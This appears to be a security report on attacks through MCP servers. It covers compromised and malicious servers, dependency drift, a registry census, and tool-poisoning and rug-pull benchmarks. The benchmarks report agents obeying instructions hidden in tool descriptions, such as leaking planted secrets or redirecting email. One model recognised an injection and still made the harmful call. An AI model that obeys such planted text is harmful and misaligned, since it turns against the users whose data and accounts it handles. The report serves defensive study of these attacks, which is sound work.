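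KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) gives the company's timeline. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October 2026, then spent several days behaving like an ordinary customer and creating test accounts. He exploited the flaw on 27 October. Mittwald noticed unusual activity on 4 November and shut the server down. It counted 56 compromised customer projects and cancelled all tokens. Mittwald said it had no sign that anyone had published customer data, and it told each affected customer whether the attacker had retrieved their files or mailboxes.

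A second attack, through the company's website, followed on the night before 12 November. Mittwald found no access to its internal systems during this attack. The MCP server was still offline on 13 November.

Mittwald believes the attacker used AI, because the logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026) notes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that conventional scripts are also faster than people and that the company offered no other evidence.

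By mid-November, Mittwald had not said what the flaw was or whether it was in its own code or in an MCP library. On 20 October, the MCP project disclosed five flaws of this general kind in its official toolkit for the programming language TypeScript. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), one could send a client's answers to a different client, and three required server developers to change their own code as well as install the update. No published evidence connects these flaws to the breach.

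Mittwald's public code contained no malicious lines. Mittwald's project description lists automated code analysis, checks for vulnerable dependencies and scans for leaked passwords. If those checks were already running in October, they did not prevent the breach. Customers also could not confirm that the remote server ran the public code.

### Knowing who published a server

Checking the publisher would have been the simplest protection against postmark-mcp. Postmark's documentation listed its official tools, and the npm package was not one of them. The same check would probably have exposed the fake exchange tools if users had relied on the exchanges' own websites rather than popularity on GitHub.

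A server can be listed in a catalogue without having been verified. Early in 2026, attackers distributed a malicious copy of a server for the Oura health-tracking ring. According to the security company Straiker, victims could find it in an MCP registry, among other places.

Checking the publisher can expose the misspelled package that begins a SANDWORM_MODE attack, but not the infected updates that the malware was built to publish from honest developers' accounts. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) reports that a later self-spreading worm, which used the same method, compromised more than 440 npm packages in August.

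Mittwald called its server an "official, published connector", and Anthropic listed it in a directory whose entries Anthropic describes as reviewed. The listing, Anthropic's *mittwald*, warns that Anthropic cannot verify that developers' tools will work as intended. Verification confirmed that customers had the right publisher, but it provided little evidence that the server was secure.

### Containers and network limits

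Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* recommends containers and network isolation for local MCP servers, which otherwise run with the user's own access. A container gives a program its own file system and access to only the folders that the user shares with it. Network isolation restricts the program to a list of approved addresses. Stacklok, which makes a tool that runs MCP servers in containers, calls isolation an effective defence but gives no measurements.

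Isolation would have been most useful against the fake exchange tools. Their malware altered Windows settings and monitored the clipboard, and a server for checking points needs access to neither. A list of approved addresses would also have blocked the download of the encrypted program, unless the attackers had hosted it at one of those addresses.

The same measures would not have stopped the copying in postmark-mcp. An email server has to be able to contact Postmark, and the theft required no other connection because Postmark itself delivered the extra copy. Snyk advised users to block the developer's domain on their own networks, but the user's machine never needed to contact it. An effective filter would have had to check the recipients of each message.

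Running MCP servers in containers would not have stopped SANDWORM_MODE either, because the malware arrived in an ordinary package and changed the assistants' settings from outside. To contain it, developers would have had to install and run all their packages in a container that held no valuable credentials. Restricting network access would have been less reliable, since the malware sent data out through GitHub, which most developers need, and could fall back on DNS.

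Mittwald already ran its server in containers. The server needed the session tokens to act for customers, so a flaw in it could expose the tokens wherever it ran.

### Narrow credentials and logs

A narrowly scoped credential permits only certain actions, on certain resources, for a limited time. Mittwald's *MCP Integration* described similar limits, with customers approving specific permissions and tokens expiring automatically. After the breach, however, the company said that a stolen session token carried all of the customer's own rights.

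According to Anthropic's listing, those rights let the server manage databases, domain settings, mailboxes and the accounts used for remote login, but for safety the connector never opened a remote session itself. That restriction limited the AI assistant, but a thief with a session token could act without the assistant. Mittwald therefore told customers to look for remote-login users they had not created.

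KIberblick recommends limiting such tokens to single projects or to read-only access. If the stolen tokens had been limited to single projects, an agency that connected an assistant to one client's website would have exposed only that website rather than every client's. The flaw would still have leaked tokens, but each would have given an attacker less access.

Narrow credentials would have made less difference in other cases. The postmark-mcp attack would have worked even with a Postmark key that could only send email. npm tokens without permission to publish would have slowed the spread of SANDWORM_MODE. Narrow credentials would not have protected a user of a fake exchange tool who pasted a replaced address and then authorised the payment themselves.

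Logs cannot prevent the first theft, but they can help stop later ones. In the postmark-mcp case, the extra recipient could appear in Postmark's delivery log. It would not have appeared in a log of the agent's tool calls, because the server left the address out of its replies. At Mittwald, the attacker had eight days before he was discovered because he had disguised his preparations as normal customer activity. Forensic analysis identified the affected projects within two days of the discovery.

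Users of postmark-mcp could also have pinned version 1.0.15, which would have kept the added line off their machines, although this alone would not have locked the versions of its dependencies.

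## A pinned MCP server whose dependencies kept changing

In the lab of the security company Corelight, an administrator's workstation ran an MCP server pinned to one exact release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although its version and configuration stayed the same. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Corelight's James Lagermann found new versions of 23 of the server's 69 packages, including the MCP development kit, the cryptography library and a library that handles login tokens.

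Nothing in Zorz's account suggests that any of the new versions was malicious. But the administrator had not approved them, and a hijacked release would have arrived the same way.

### Why the pin did not hold

The workstation's coding assistants started their servers with uvx, a package runner for Python. Each configuration entry named an exact version or saved state of the code, which fixed the server's own files. However, a server needs other packages, and those need further packages in turn, called transitive dependencies.

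A package usually declares a range of acceptable versions for each dependency. Suppose version 3.1 of a server accepts any version of a web library from 1.2 up to, but not including, 2.0. On Monday the newest version in that range is 1.2.5, so the installer picks it. The library's developers release 1.2.6 on Wednesday, and a Thursday installation of the same version 3.1 of the server picks 1.2.6 instead.

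A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every package, often with a checksum for detecting altered files. One community server at Corelight had a lock file, but uvx skipped it and used the declared version ranges. So whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment (the folder of installed packages), it again chose versions of the server's roughly 60 dependencies from PyPI.

Other package systems have the same gap. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains that an npm lock file applies only to the top-level application. When a package is installed as a dependency, its own lock file has no effect, so its developers may test with a different set of packages from the one their users run.

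Users get little sign of a rebuild. Astral, which makes uvx, describes the environment as disposable in its documentation. uvx caches a copy to save time and automatically creates a new one if that copy disappears.

Users sometimes notice a dependency update because it breaks the server. In August 2025, users of an MCP server for Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs, had problems after uvx updated the server's dependencies. In a Lean community discussion (2025), the developer announced a new release that accepted only one version of the MCP development kit. Users had to restart the server to get the release, which arrived through the same automatic update process that had caused the problem.

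Pinning each direct dependency, as the Lean developer did for the development kit, still leaves indirect dependencies free to change. He et al. simulated a year of npm updates and found that this kind of pinning could increase exposure to malicious updates in projects with 498 or more dependencies, which made up about 26% of the GitHub projects in their data. They attribute the effect to the way npm chooses versions. Unlike Python's installers, npm can install several versions of one package side by side, so the result may not apply to a Python server with 69 packages, but it is a reason to lock every package rather than only the direct dependencies.

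### How often new code arrived, and what it could reach

Corelight counted 162 launches of one server in a single week. uvx usually reused a cached copy, but it had still built that same release 19 times, about once every two days.

Zorz reports that Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installed the server or built a container image for it. Dependencies fetched only at installation or build would change less often. The sample was not random, so the 66% is only a rough guide to MCP servers in general. Lagermann said that every administrator he had talked to used at least one server with this problem.

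In one week, the workstation's servers connected to 11 management systems more than 1,600 times. Among these systems were the firewall and the one that collects the company's security logs. A dependency runs with the same access as the server that loads it, so a hijacked library could have used the administrator's credentials to reach the firewall, and perhaps the logs where a defender would look for the intrusion.

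### Two attacks through PyPI

Zorz cites a June 2026 attack on PyPI as an example of the danger. Like SANDWORM_MODE, it used a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads with stolen credentials. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes how attackers published malicious versions of six real packages in under a minute on 8 June. The malware searched for cloud credentials, password stores and the keys of coding assistants such as Claude, Codex and Gemini.

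Endor Labs reported the six releases, and PyPI quarantined each between 3 and 23 minutes after publication. Even so, the attackers' GitHub account began receiving stolen data within 20 minutes.

The same wave included packages with MCP in their names, and SecurityWeek puts the total at 29 or more. But SC Media reports that the attackers had created the MCP-themed packages from scratch. Existing servers would not have depended on them, so a rebuild would not have fetched them. A rebuild could have fetched the six hijacked packages, but they were tools for genetics and related research, which few firewall-management servers would need. The June wave shows that attackers wanted the keys of AI assistants, but it is weaker evidence about drift in MCP servers.

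An earlier attack matches Corelight's finding more closely. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library with 15 to 20 million installations a week. An engineer at FutureSearch was among the victims. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, he recounts that the Cursor code editor automatically started an MCP server through uvx. The server accepted any version of LiteLLM, and uvx downloaded a malicious one minutes after the attackers uploaded it.

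The engineer noticed the malware only because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until his computer froze. The server was mostly out of use by then, and the attack did not involve the language model.

PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload, by which time people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Based on the usual installation rate, PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs didn't pin a version and took the latest one. A similar attack on another package, telnyx, lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes.

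### The chance of a rebuild during an attack

Suppose uvx rebuilds a server's environment every 48 hours, and a hijacked version of one dependency stays public for 6 hours. If the attack is equally likely to begin at any point between two rebuilds, the chance that a rebuild happens while that version is public is 6/48, or one in eight.

The measured exposure times give lower figures.

| Time the release stayed public | Basis | Chance that a rebuild falls within it |
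|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Assumption | 12.5% (1 in 8) |
| 3 hours 42 minutes | telnyx, PyPI | 7.7% (1 in 13) |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | LiteLLM, PyPI | 5.3% (1 in 19) |
| 23 minutes | Longest of the six June releases, Raj | 0.8% (1 in 125) |

These are the chances for one machine and one attack on a package that the server uses, assuming that the declared version range accepts the malicious version. They don't measure how often such attacks happen. If ten workstations rebuilt the same server on independent schedules, the chance that at least one would rebuild it during a 6-hour attack would be about 74%.

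The weakest assumption is that rebuilds are independent of new releases. If the launcher checked for newer packages at every start, the malicious release would trigger a rebuild. At 162 starts a week, or nearly one an hour, a 6-hour attack during working hours would almost certainly coincide with a start. Corelight observed that most launches reused the cache, but this does not rule out a check at every start, because the launcher would still reuse the cache when it found nothing new.

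A bad build can also remain on users' machines after PyPI quarantines it, because quarantine only stops new downloads. The FutureSearch engineer found the malicious package in his uvx cache.

### Freezing a server

Corelight fixed this by freezing the whole set of packages. For each of five servers, the team chose one exact state of the code and installed it once from a lock file with checksums. It then launched the installed copy directly, without uvx, and switched off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their installed packages matched the first day's list every time.

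This confirms that freezing dependencies stops drift, but it does not measure how many attacks freezing would prevent, because Corelight reported none against these servers during the trial.

Willison (2026) quotes an announcement by PyPI's Seth Larson that the registry now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before that change in July 2026, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a release that people had trusted for years, though Larson knew of no case of this happening. Checksums are an important part of the method because they would have exposed such a file, while a list of version numbers would not. PyPI therefore warns that pip freeze, the common command for recording installed Python packages, does not produce a lock file, because it saves only names and versions.

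Freezing a package also preserves any malicious code already in it. Someone who froze postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 would have kept the line that copied their email. Users can't freeze a remote server, because its operator can change its code and the tools it advertises. FutureSearch nonetheless moved its own server off users' machines after the attack, so that a bad dependency could no longer reach their files. This makes users depend on how well the operator manages its packages.

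### Old flaws against new malware

When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, presumably because the lock file was out of date. Some of these packages were important for security.

*Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of how flaws spread through JavaScript packages, advises developers to accept small updates automatically instead of pinning one version. It found that nearly a quarter of packages still relied on vulnerable or outdated versions, and it attributes this more to slow adoption of patches than to slow publication.

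Automatic updates help only while someone is writing patches. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned MCP servers that appear in their training data. Such a server's declared version ranges may bring in newer dependencies, but nobody fixes the serious flaws in the server itself.

The two risks also differ in how quickly they cause harm. He and colleagues point out that many accidental flaws are hard to exploit, whereas malicious code can do damage as soon as it runs. To exploit a flaw in a dependency, an attacker must also get suitable input to it, and an agent's input rarely reaches the known flaws. For a server that holds firewall credentials, these differences favour freezing, provided someone keeps the frozen copy up to date. A user who freezes a server and then forgets it may eventually be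 worse off than one who lets it update. Lagermann scans the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning.

### Waiting before an update

A waiting period is a compromise between the two policies. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, which gives researchers time to find malware and the registry time to remove it. PyPI suggests three days as an example, which would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx because PyPI quarantined both in under four hours.

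In a related method for automated workflows, Willison gives uvx a fixed date, and it chooses the newest package versions available on that date. The packages stay the same until he moves the date forward, but the date does not verify the files as checksums do.

Some projects already use waiting periods. GitHub added the option to Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates, in July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted the feature by the end of April 2026, most commonly with a seven-day delay. The study covered which projects adopted waiting periods and how they set them, but did not evaluate whether the waiting periods were effective.

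A waiting period works only if someone discovers the malware before the period ends. Automated scanners caught the June releases within minutes, without relying on reports from victims. With LiteLLM, PyPI relied on reports from users, including the FutureSearch engineer whose computer had frozen. If everyone had waited three days, those reports might have come later. Quieter malware can also go undetected for longer than the waiting period. The public threat database listed postmark-mcp nine days after the malicious version appeared, so a seven-day wait would have ended before the listing.

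Waiting also delays security patches. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a vulnerability scanner, and notes that Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default. A uvx user who sets a delay by hand has to watch for urgent patches and make exceptions for them.

Server developers and registries could take over some of this work. Lagermann notified the people responsible for the 23 servers he found. One company that hosts an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem, and one vendor is repackaging its server. In a simulation by He and colleagues, pinning the dependencies of 100 carefully chosen npm packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their complete locked set of dependencies to the people who install them, which uvx did not do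 with the community server's lock file.

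## A census of the MCP registry: servers that change under the same name

A lock file pins the packages a server depends on, but people who install servers by name also rely on the registry entry, which the publisher can change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often publishers do so. Kraishan downloaded every entry in the official MCP registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025.

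Kraishan also fetched and scanned source code for 14,353 of the servers, about two-thirds of the total. Nearly all the others listed no GitHub repository or linked to one that no longer existed. Most servers in the registry were obscure, and half had at most one star on GitHub.

### What changed between versions

A version record contains a description of the server, the packages a client should install and the endpoint, or web address, of any remote server. Kraishan compared successive records for the 8,900 servers with more than one version and found that 51.1% had changed at least one of the three.

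In the census, a change is silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. By this definition, 40.6% of the servers had changed silently. However, the definition includes every edit to a description, and about nine in ten of the silently changed servers had an edited description. An edit could correct a typo or give the server a new purpose. Kraishan did not separate the two, so the 40.6% measures how unstable the entries are but not how dangerous they are.

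A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) deserves more attention because they kept their registry names but moved their remote endpoint to a different host. A client that takes the address from the registry would then send its requests, and any data in them, to the new host. Kraishan assumes most of these moves were routine, such as a switch to a new hosting company, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

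Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Many developers were probably correcting a first release, but a user's review of the entry in the morning could have been out of date by the evening.

A larger gap is that the registry does not store tool definitions, which are the names, descriptions and input schemas that the model reads. Clients get these directly from the server, so an operator can rewrite every tool description on a remote server without publishing a new version or changing the registry entry. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from source code, but only as they stood in August, so the census cannot measure how often they change.

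### Who is at the other end

Control of a remote server can also change without a new registry record. In October 2026, OX Security reported on 15,465 server listings from five registries, which pointed to 5,095 different hostnames. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked. Six of them were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would take over the server's name and receive requests from any agent still set up to use it.

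OX also found that 0.45% of the hostnames, or about 23, used services that connect a personal computer to the public internet. Another 15.6% led to machines outside the United States. Foreign hosting may break a company's rules about where its data can go, but it isn't evidence of an attack or a flaw.

OX sells security products, and its research lead wrote the article, which advertises the company's full report and a webinar. The article's claim that MCP marketplaces have no review is too broad, since the official registry checks who controls a name and Anthropic describes its own directory as reviewed. The figures on hostnames are easier to trust because other researchers could repeat the lookups. OX rightly adds that a remote server may run different code from its public repository, which limits what source code scans, including Kraishan's, can establish.

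### Why drift and serious findings go together

Among the 6,699 servers that had several versions and scanned code, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding in their code (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42).

Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one. Suppose 8 of 100 unchanged servers have a serious finding, so their odds are 8 to 92, or 0.087. Multiplying by 2.96 gives odds of about 0.257 for the changed servers, or roughly 20 in 100. In this example, a serious finding is about two and a half times as common among the changed servers, although the odds are about three times as high.

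The odds ratio does not show that changing an entry makes the code less secure. Kraishan suggests that hasty or informal development may cause both the changes and the insecure code. Project size could also contribute. In a separate analysis, the odds of a serious finding nearly doubled with every 2.7-fold increase in the number of files, partly because a scanner is more likely to find something in more code. The comparison between changed and unchanged servers did not adjust for size, age or the number of versions. A server with thirty versions has had more opportunities to change its description than one with two, and it probably has more code.

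Drift can still help a reviewer decide which servers to inspect first, because anyone can see it in the registry without reading code. GitHub stars are less useful. Serious findings were most common in the second-lowest tenth of servers by popularity (18.6%) and least common in the top tenth (7.5%), with no steady trend in between.

### How many of the findings were real

Kraishan's scanner used 31 regular expressions to look for eight kinds of weakness. It flagged 2,183 servers. Of these, 1,599 (11.14% of all servers scanned) had a finding in a class that Kraishan rated high severity. To measure the scanner's accuracy, one person labelled 414 items by hand: 42 findings from each of seven classes, and 120 files where the scanner had found nothing. The eighth class, tool poisoning, had no findings to label.

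| Weakness | Severity | Servers flagged | Precision | Share of servers after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | Low | 425 | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| User's login token passed on to another service | High | 98 | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Network access without a login | High | 1,373 | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unchecked requests to outside addresses | Medium | 191 | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | Medium | 99 | 0.38 | 0.26% |
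| Permissions broader than necessary | Medium | 127 | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Command injection | High | 152 | 0.17 | 0.18% |

Precision was high for problems that can be identified from the text alone, such as a missing version number, but low for those that depend on what the program later does with a value. For command injection, a rule can match code that runs a system command but can't determine whether an outsider's text ever reaches that command.

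Across the seven classes, 165 of the 294 labelled findings were correct, a pooled precision of 0.56. This figure gives each class equal weight, although some were much more common than others. Weighting the classes by the number of servers flagged in each would raise precision to about 0.68.

To correct the share of servers with serious findings, Kraishan multiplied the observed share for each class by that class's precision. Network access without a login falls from 9.57% to 6.83%, token passing from 0.68% to 0.54%, and command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%. The corrected shares add up to 7.55%, which Kraishan reports as roughly 7.6%. This sum counts servers with two kinds of serious weakness twice, but the effect is small because there were at most 24 of them.

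Most of what remains comes from unsafe settings rather than attacks. Typical examples are servers that accept connections from any machine on the network or have their login checks switched off. Kraishan blames the templates that developers start from and recommends that new servers accept only local connections by default.

The correction depends on the judgement of one rater, who followed written rules and counted undecidable cases as false alarms. Without a second rater, it is unknown how often another expert would have disagreed. The sample for each class was also small. The precision of 0.17 for command injection is based on 42 findings and is compatible with a true value between 0.08 and 0.31.

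The correction also removes false alarms but doesn't add the weaknesses that the scanner missed. The rater found a real problem in 2 (1.7%) of the 120 files that the scanner had passed. The census scanned about 17 files per server, so if those 120 files were typical and the misses fell at random, the scanner would have missed a problem in around a quarter of servers. Two files are far too few to support that estimate, but they suggest that the true share could be well above 7.6%.

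### Tool poisoning and rug pulls

In tool poisoning, instructions hidden in a tool's definition reach the model when the agent loads its list of tools, so they can take effect even if the agent never calls that tool. In a rug pull, a server is harmless until users have approved it and then becomes malicious. The change may be in the server's code, as with postmark-mcp, or in its tool definitions. If it is in the definitions, the rug pull is also tool poisoning, and it affects users who had reviewed a harmless description.

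Kraishan reports tool poisoning in 0 of the census's 14,353 servers and calculates that the true rate is at most 0.027%. But the rules for detecting poisoning searched only tool definitions, which were recovered from just 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. With 0 cases in 4,238, the true rate could be as high as about 0.09%. Both limits also assume that the rules would have recognised the poisoned instructions. Obvious poisoning is therefore rare in the public registry, but the census can't rule out disguised instructions or ones that a remote server adds later.

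Benchmarks measure how well the attack works when someone tries it. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases built from 45 real MCP servers. In each case, the model received the server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary user request. An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to do what the poisoned description asked, for example by reading a private file or changing the recipient of an email.

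Across 20 model configurations, the attack had an average success rate of 36.5%, with a high of 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. More capable models were often easier to manipulate, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their greater skill at following instructions. Switching on step-by-step reasoning roughly tripled the attack's average success rate against the Qwen3 models.

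All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports success rates from 0.4% to 49.7% across 18 models tested in July 2026.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
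| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The test combined each model with 45 attack scenarios and 12 agent frameworks, the software libraries that connect models to tools. Each agent had access to a harmless server, a malicious one and a folder with a planted secret. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. This average depends on which models the researchers chose, so the figures for individual models are more useful.

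The planted secret reached the researchers' collection point in 255 runs, about 3% of all valid runs. In most of the other successes, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted but no data left the machine, often because the call went to a dummy tool on the malicious server that only recorded it. A real attacker's server would have received the contents of such a call, so 3% probably understates the damage the same behaviour could cause.

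Anthropic's newest models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli note that their scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data. A new attack designed for a particular model might succeed more often.

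Tests in web browsers also suggest that newer models resist only some attacks better. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two older models. Most attacks that relied on misleading tool descriptions succeeded less often against the newer models, and the success rate of one fell from 74% to 59%. Attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

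The twelve frameworks offered almost no deliberate protection. Shaikh and Montaruli read their code and found that all of them passed tool descriptions to the model unchecked. In nine of them, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was lower in Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block attacks that imitated a genuine tool.

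The researchers built a pattern-based check of the descriptions, which rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they referred to another tool on the same server, as helpful documentation often does.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Protocol rules could help prevent these attacks because every compliant client and server must follow them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a major revision of MCP on 28 July 2026. The revision strengthened the rules for logging in but left users with little protection against a server that changes its tools.

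The largest change was the removal of sessions. Previously, a client opened a session with a remote server and attached the session's identifier to every later request. According to a post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries everything the server needs, so any of an operator's machines can answer it. A server that must remember something between calls gives the model a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model includes it in later calls.

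One of the two authorisation changes that have the most direct effect on security protects clients from mix-up attacks. Users of a remote server often log in through an authorisation server, which checks who they are and issues access tokens. In a mix-up attack, an attacker tricks a client that deals with many such servers into sending a login code issued by one of them to another. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client must now compare the issuer named in a login response with the one it had on record before it uses the code. The check applies only if the response names an issuer, which authorisation servers should do but don't have to. The maintainers expect a future version to reject responses that don't name an issuer.

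The other change ties a client's registration credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. If an MCP server switches to a different authorisation server, the client must register again and may not reuse the old credentials. This would protect those credentials in some of the endpoint moves that Kraishan counted. It would make no difference if the new host kept the old authorisation server, or if the MCP server required no login.

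The rules for tools are weaker. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to change its list of tools over time. A server that offers change notices should send one to clients that have asked for them, but a hostile operator can leave it out. Each list now comes with a period during which the client may reuse its saved copy, which saves traffic but doesn't guarantee that the tools will stay the same. When the period ends, the client may fetch a new list, but these rules don't require it to compare the two lists or ask the user.

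The maintainers do not present the protocol as a safeguard against dishonest servers. In a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they describe the labels a server uses to mark a tool as read-only or destructive as hints, because an untrusted server can lie. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

### The dispute over handles

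Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. Kale, who builds agent systems, focuses on handles, which are ordinary text in the agent's conversation. Someone who can read that conversation or plant text in it may be able to steal or substitute a handle. Kale concludes that servers must check every request because security tools no longer have a session to monitor.

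The specification comes close to answering this criticism. It describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", meaning that knowing a handle should not be enough to use it. On servers with a login, the operator should check on every call whether the user has a right to that basket or file. On servers without a login, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the handle should be impossible to guess and should expire.

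This answers the technical objection but supports Kale's broader point. The specification explicitly offers this advice as guidance, not a requirement, so protection depends on each developer following it. If planted text causes the model to use the wrong handle and that handle belongs to the same user, even a careful check will treat the request as legitimate.

Kale's headline is stronger than the argument that follows. A stolen handle works as a credential only if the server has no login or skips the recommended check. Kale gives no example of an attack that used a stolen handle.

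### Who can address which risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, publishes a top ten of MCP risks. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, assigned each risk to the part of the system best placed to control it. They considered the server, the protocol and also gateways, which sit between agents and servers and can inspect traffic across all of them.

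| Where the main control belongs | Risks | Confidence in the control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Exposed tokens and secrets; excessive privileges; weak login and permission checks | High | Developers can test the control, and only a bug would defeat it |
| Server | Tampered dependencies; command injection | Medium | The threat can begin outside the server, in upstream code or a misled model |
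| Gateway | Missing logs; servers running without approval | Medium | One server cannot see what the others are doing |
| Protocol | Tool poisoning; hijacking of the agent's task; oversharing of context | Low | Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel |

Server developers and operators can therefore do the most about the weaknesses that were common in Kraishan's census, such as missing logins, and the least about tool poisoning, because even a well-built server cannot control the descriptions that another server sends to the same agent.

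Krakauer and Schaad tried the framework on one company's file-transfer server. The developers had tried to mark which text was data and which was trusted, but this failed because nothing in MCP recognises such marks. This is a single case observed by one of the participants, and the confidence levels are judgements rather than measured rates. Classifying tool poisoning as a protocol problem may also overstate what a change to the protocol could fix. A future version of MCP could carry the marks, but a model would still have to act on them.

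The mapping leaves out the client and the host application, although both can act before a tool call goes ahead. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a similar analysis with six layers. It describes the host as the last point at which software can check a model's request before a tool runs. It also compares existing defences with known attacks and finds that most defences protect individual tools, while the host, the network connection and the supply chain have persistent gaps.

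Developers disagree about who should fill those gaps. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. The team behind MCP's software development kit replied that the protection against rug pulls is reviewing tool calls in the host, not a notice the attacker controls. LangChain, a framework developer, replied that its library is supposed to pass on what a server sends. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, said that users should connect only to servers they trust.

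Each reply is reasonable on its own, and a hostile server would indeed not announce its own rug pull. But a person reviewing a call sees only what the agent is about to do, not whether a tool's description has changed.

### Pinning, signing and provenance

A client could detect such a change by pinning tool definitions. When the user approves a server, the client stores a hash of each tool's description and input schema. Each time it fetches the list again, it compares the new hashes with the stored ones. If even one character differs, the client blocks the tool until the user has seen the old and new text. The check doesn't rely on the server to report changes, and Shaikh and Montaruli expect it to need very little computing power. None of the frameworks they examined pinned tool definitions.

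Pinning has two main weaknesses. It accepts whatever definition the server sends first, so a tool that is poisoned from the start will pass every later comparison. It also checks only the tool's definition, not its code. The line that copied emails in postmark-mcp did not change the tool's inputs or description, so the hashes would have matched.

Frequent alerts could also lead users to approve changes without reading them. The registry gives a rough idea of how often they might appear. Over about eleven months, Kraishan counted 441 endpoint moves and 4,909 changes to server descriptions among the 8,900 servers with several versions. Someone who used 20 such servers would have seen about one alert for a new host and 11 for new descriptions. A user can reasonably investigate one alert a year. Nobody has measured how often tool definitions change, so we don't know how many alerts pinning them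 would produce.

Kraishan recommends that clients record each server's host now and warn the user if it changes. The registry should store a version history of tool definitions and require new consent when an endpoint moves to another host. A public history would also let researchers find rug pulls that individual users missed, provided the registry checked that remote servers offered the tools registered for them.

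If a publisher signs a tool definition, the client can verify who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. This would expose an impostor or the buyer of an expired domain, because neither would have the publisher's key. A publisher who turned hostile, or a thief who had stolen the key, could still sign the new definition and go undetected.

Provenance records show which source code and build process produced a package. They would help reviewers confirm that a downloaded server matches its public repository, but users have no comparable way to check the code running on a remote operator's machine.

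*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes a bill of materials for MCP servers that records, besides the usual list of components, each tool's description, its risky inputs and whether the server checks them. In tests on three kinds of workflow, the researchers found 27 problems from these records before hardening the servers and 16 afterwards. They could trace data passing from one tool to another only while the agent was running, not from the records alone.

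So far, the case for pinning and signing tool definitions is supported mostly by argument. Shaikh and Montaruli tested their pattern-based check but left change detection for future work, so they did not measure how many rug pulls change detection would stop. Neither pinning nor signing covers the results a tool returns, and an honest server with a pinned and signed definition can still return an email or web page that someone else wrote.

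## Instructions hidden in what agents read: an experiment on 200 skills and the cases of 2026

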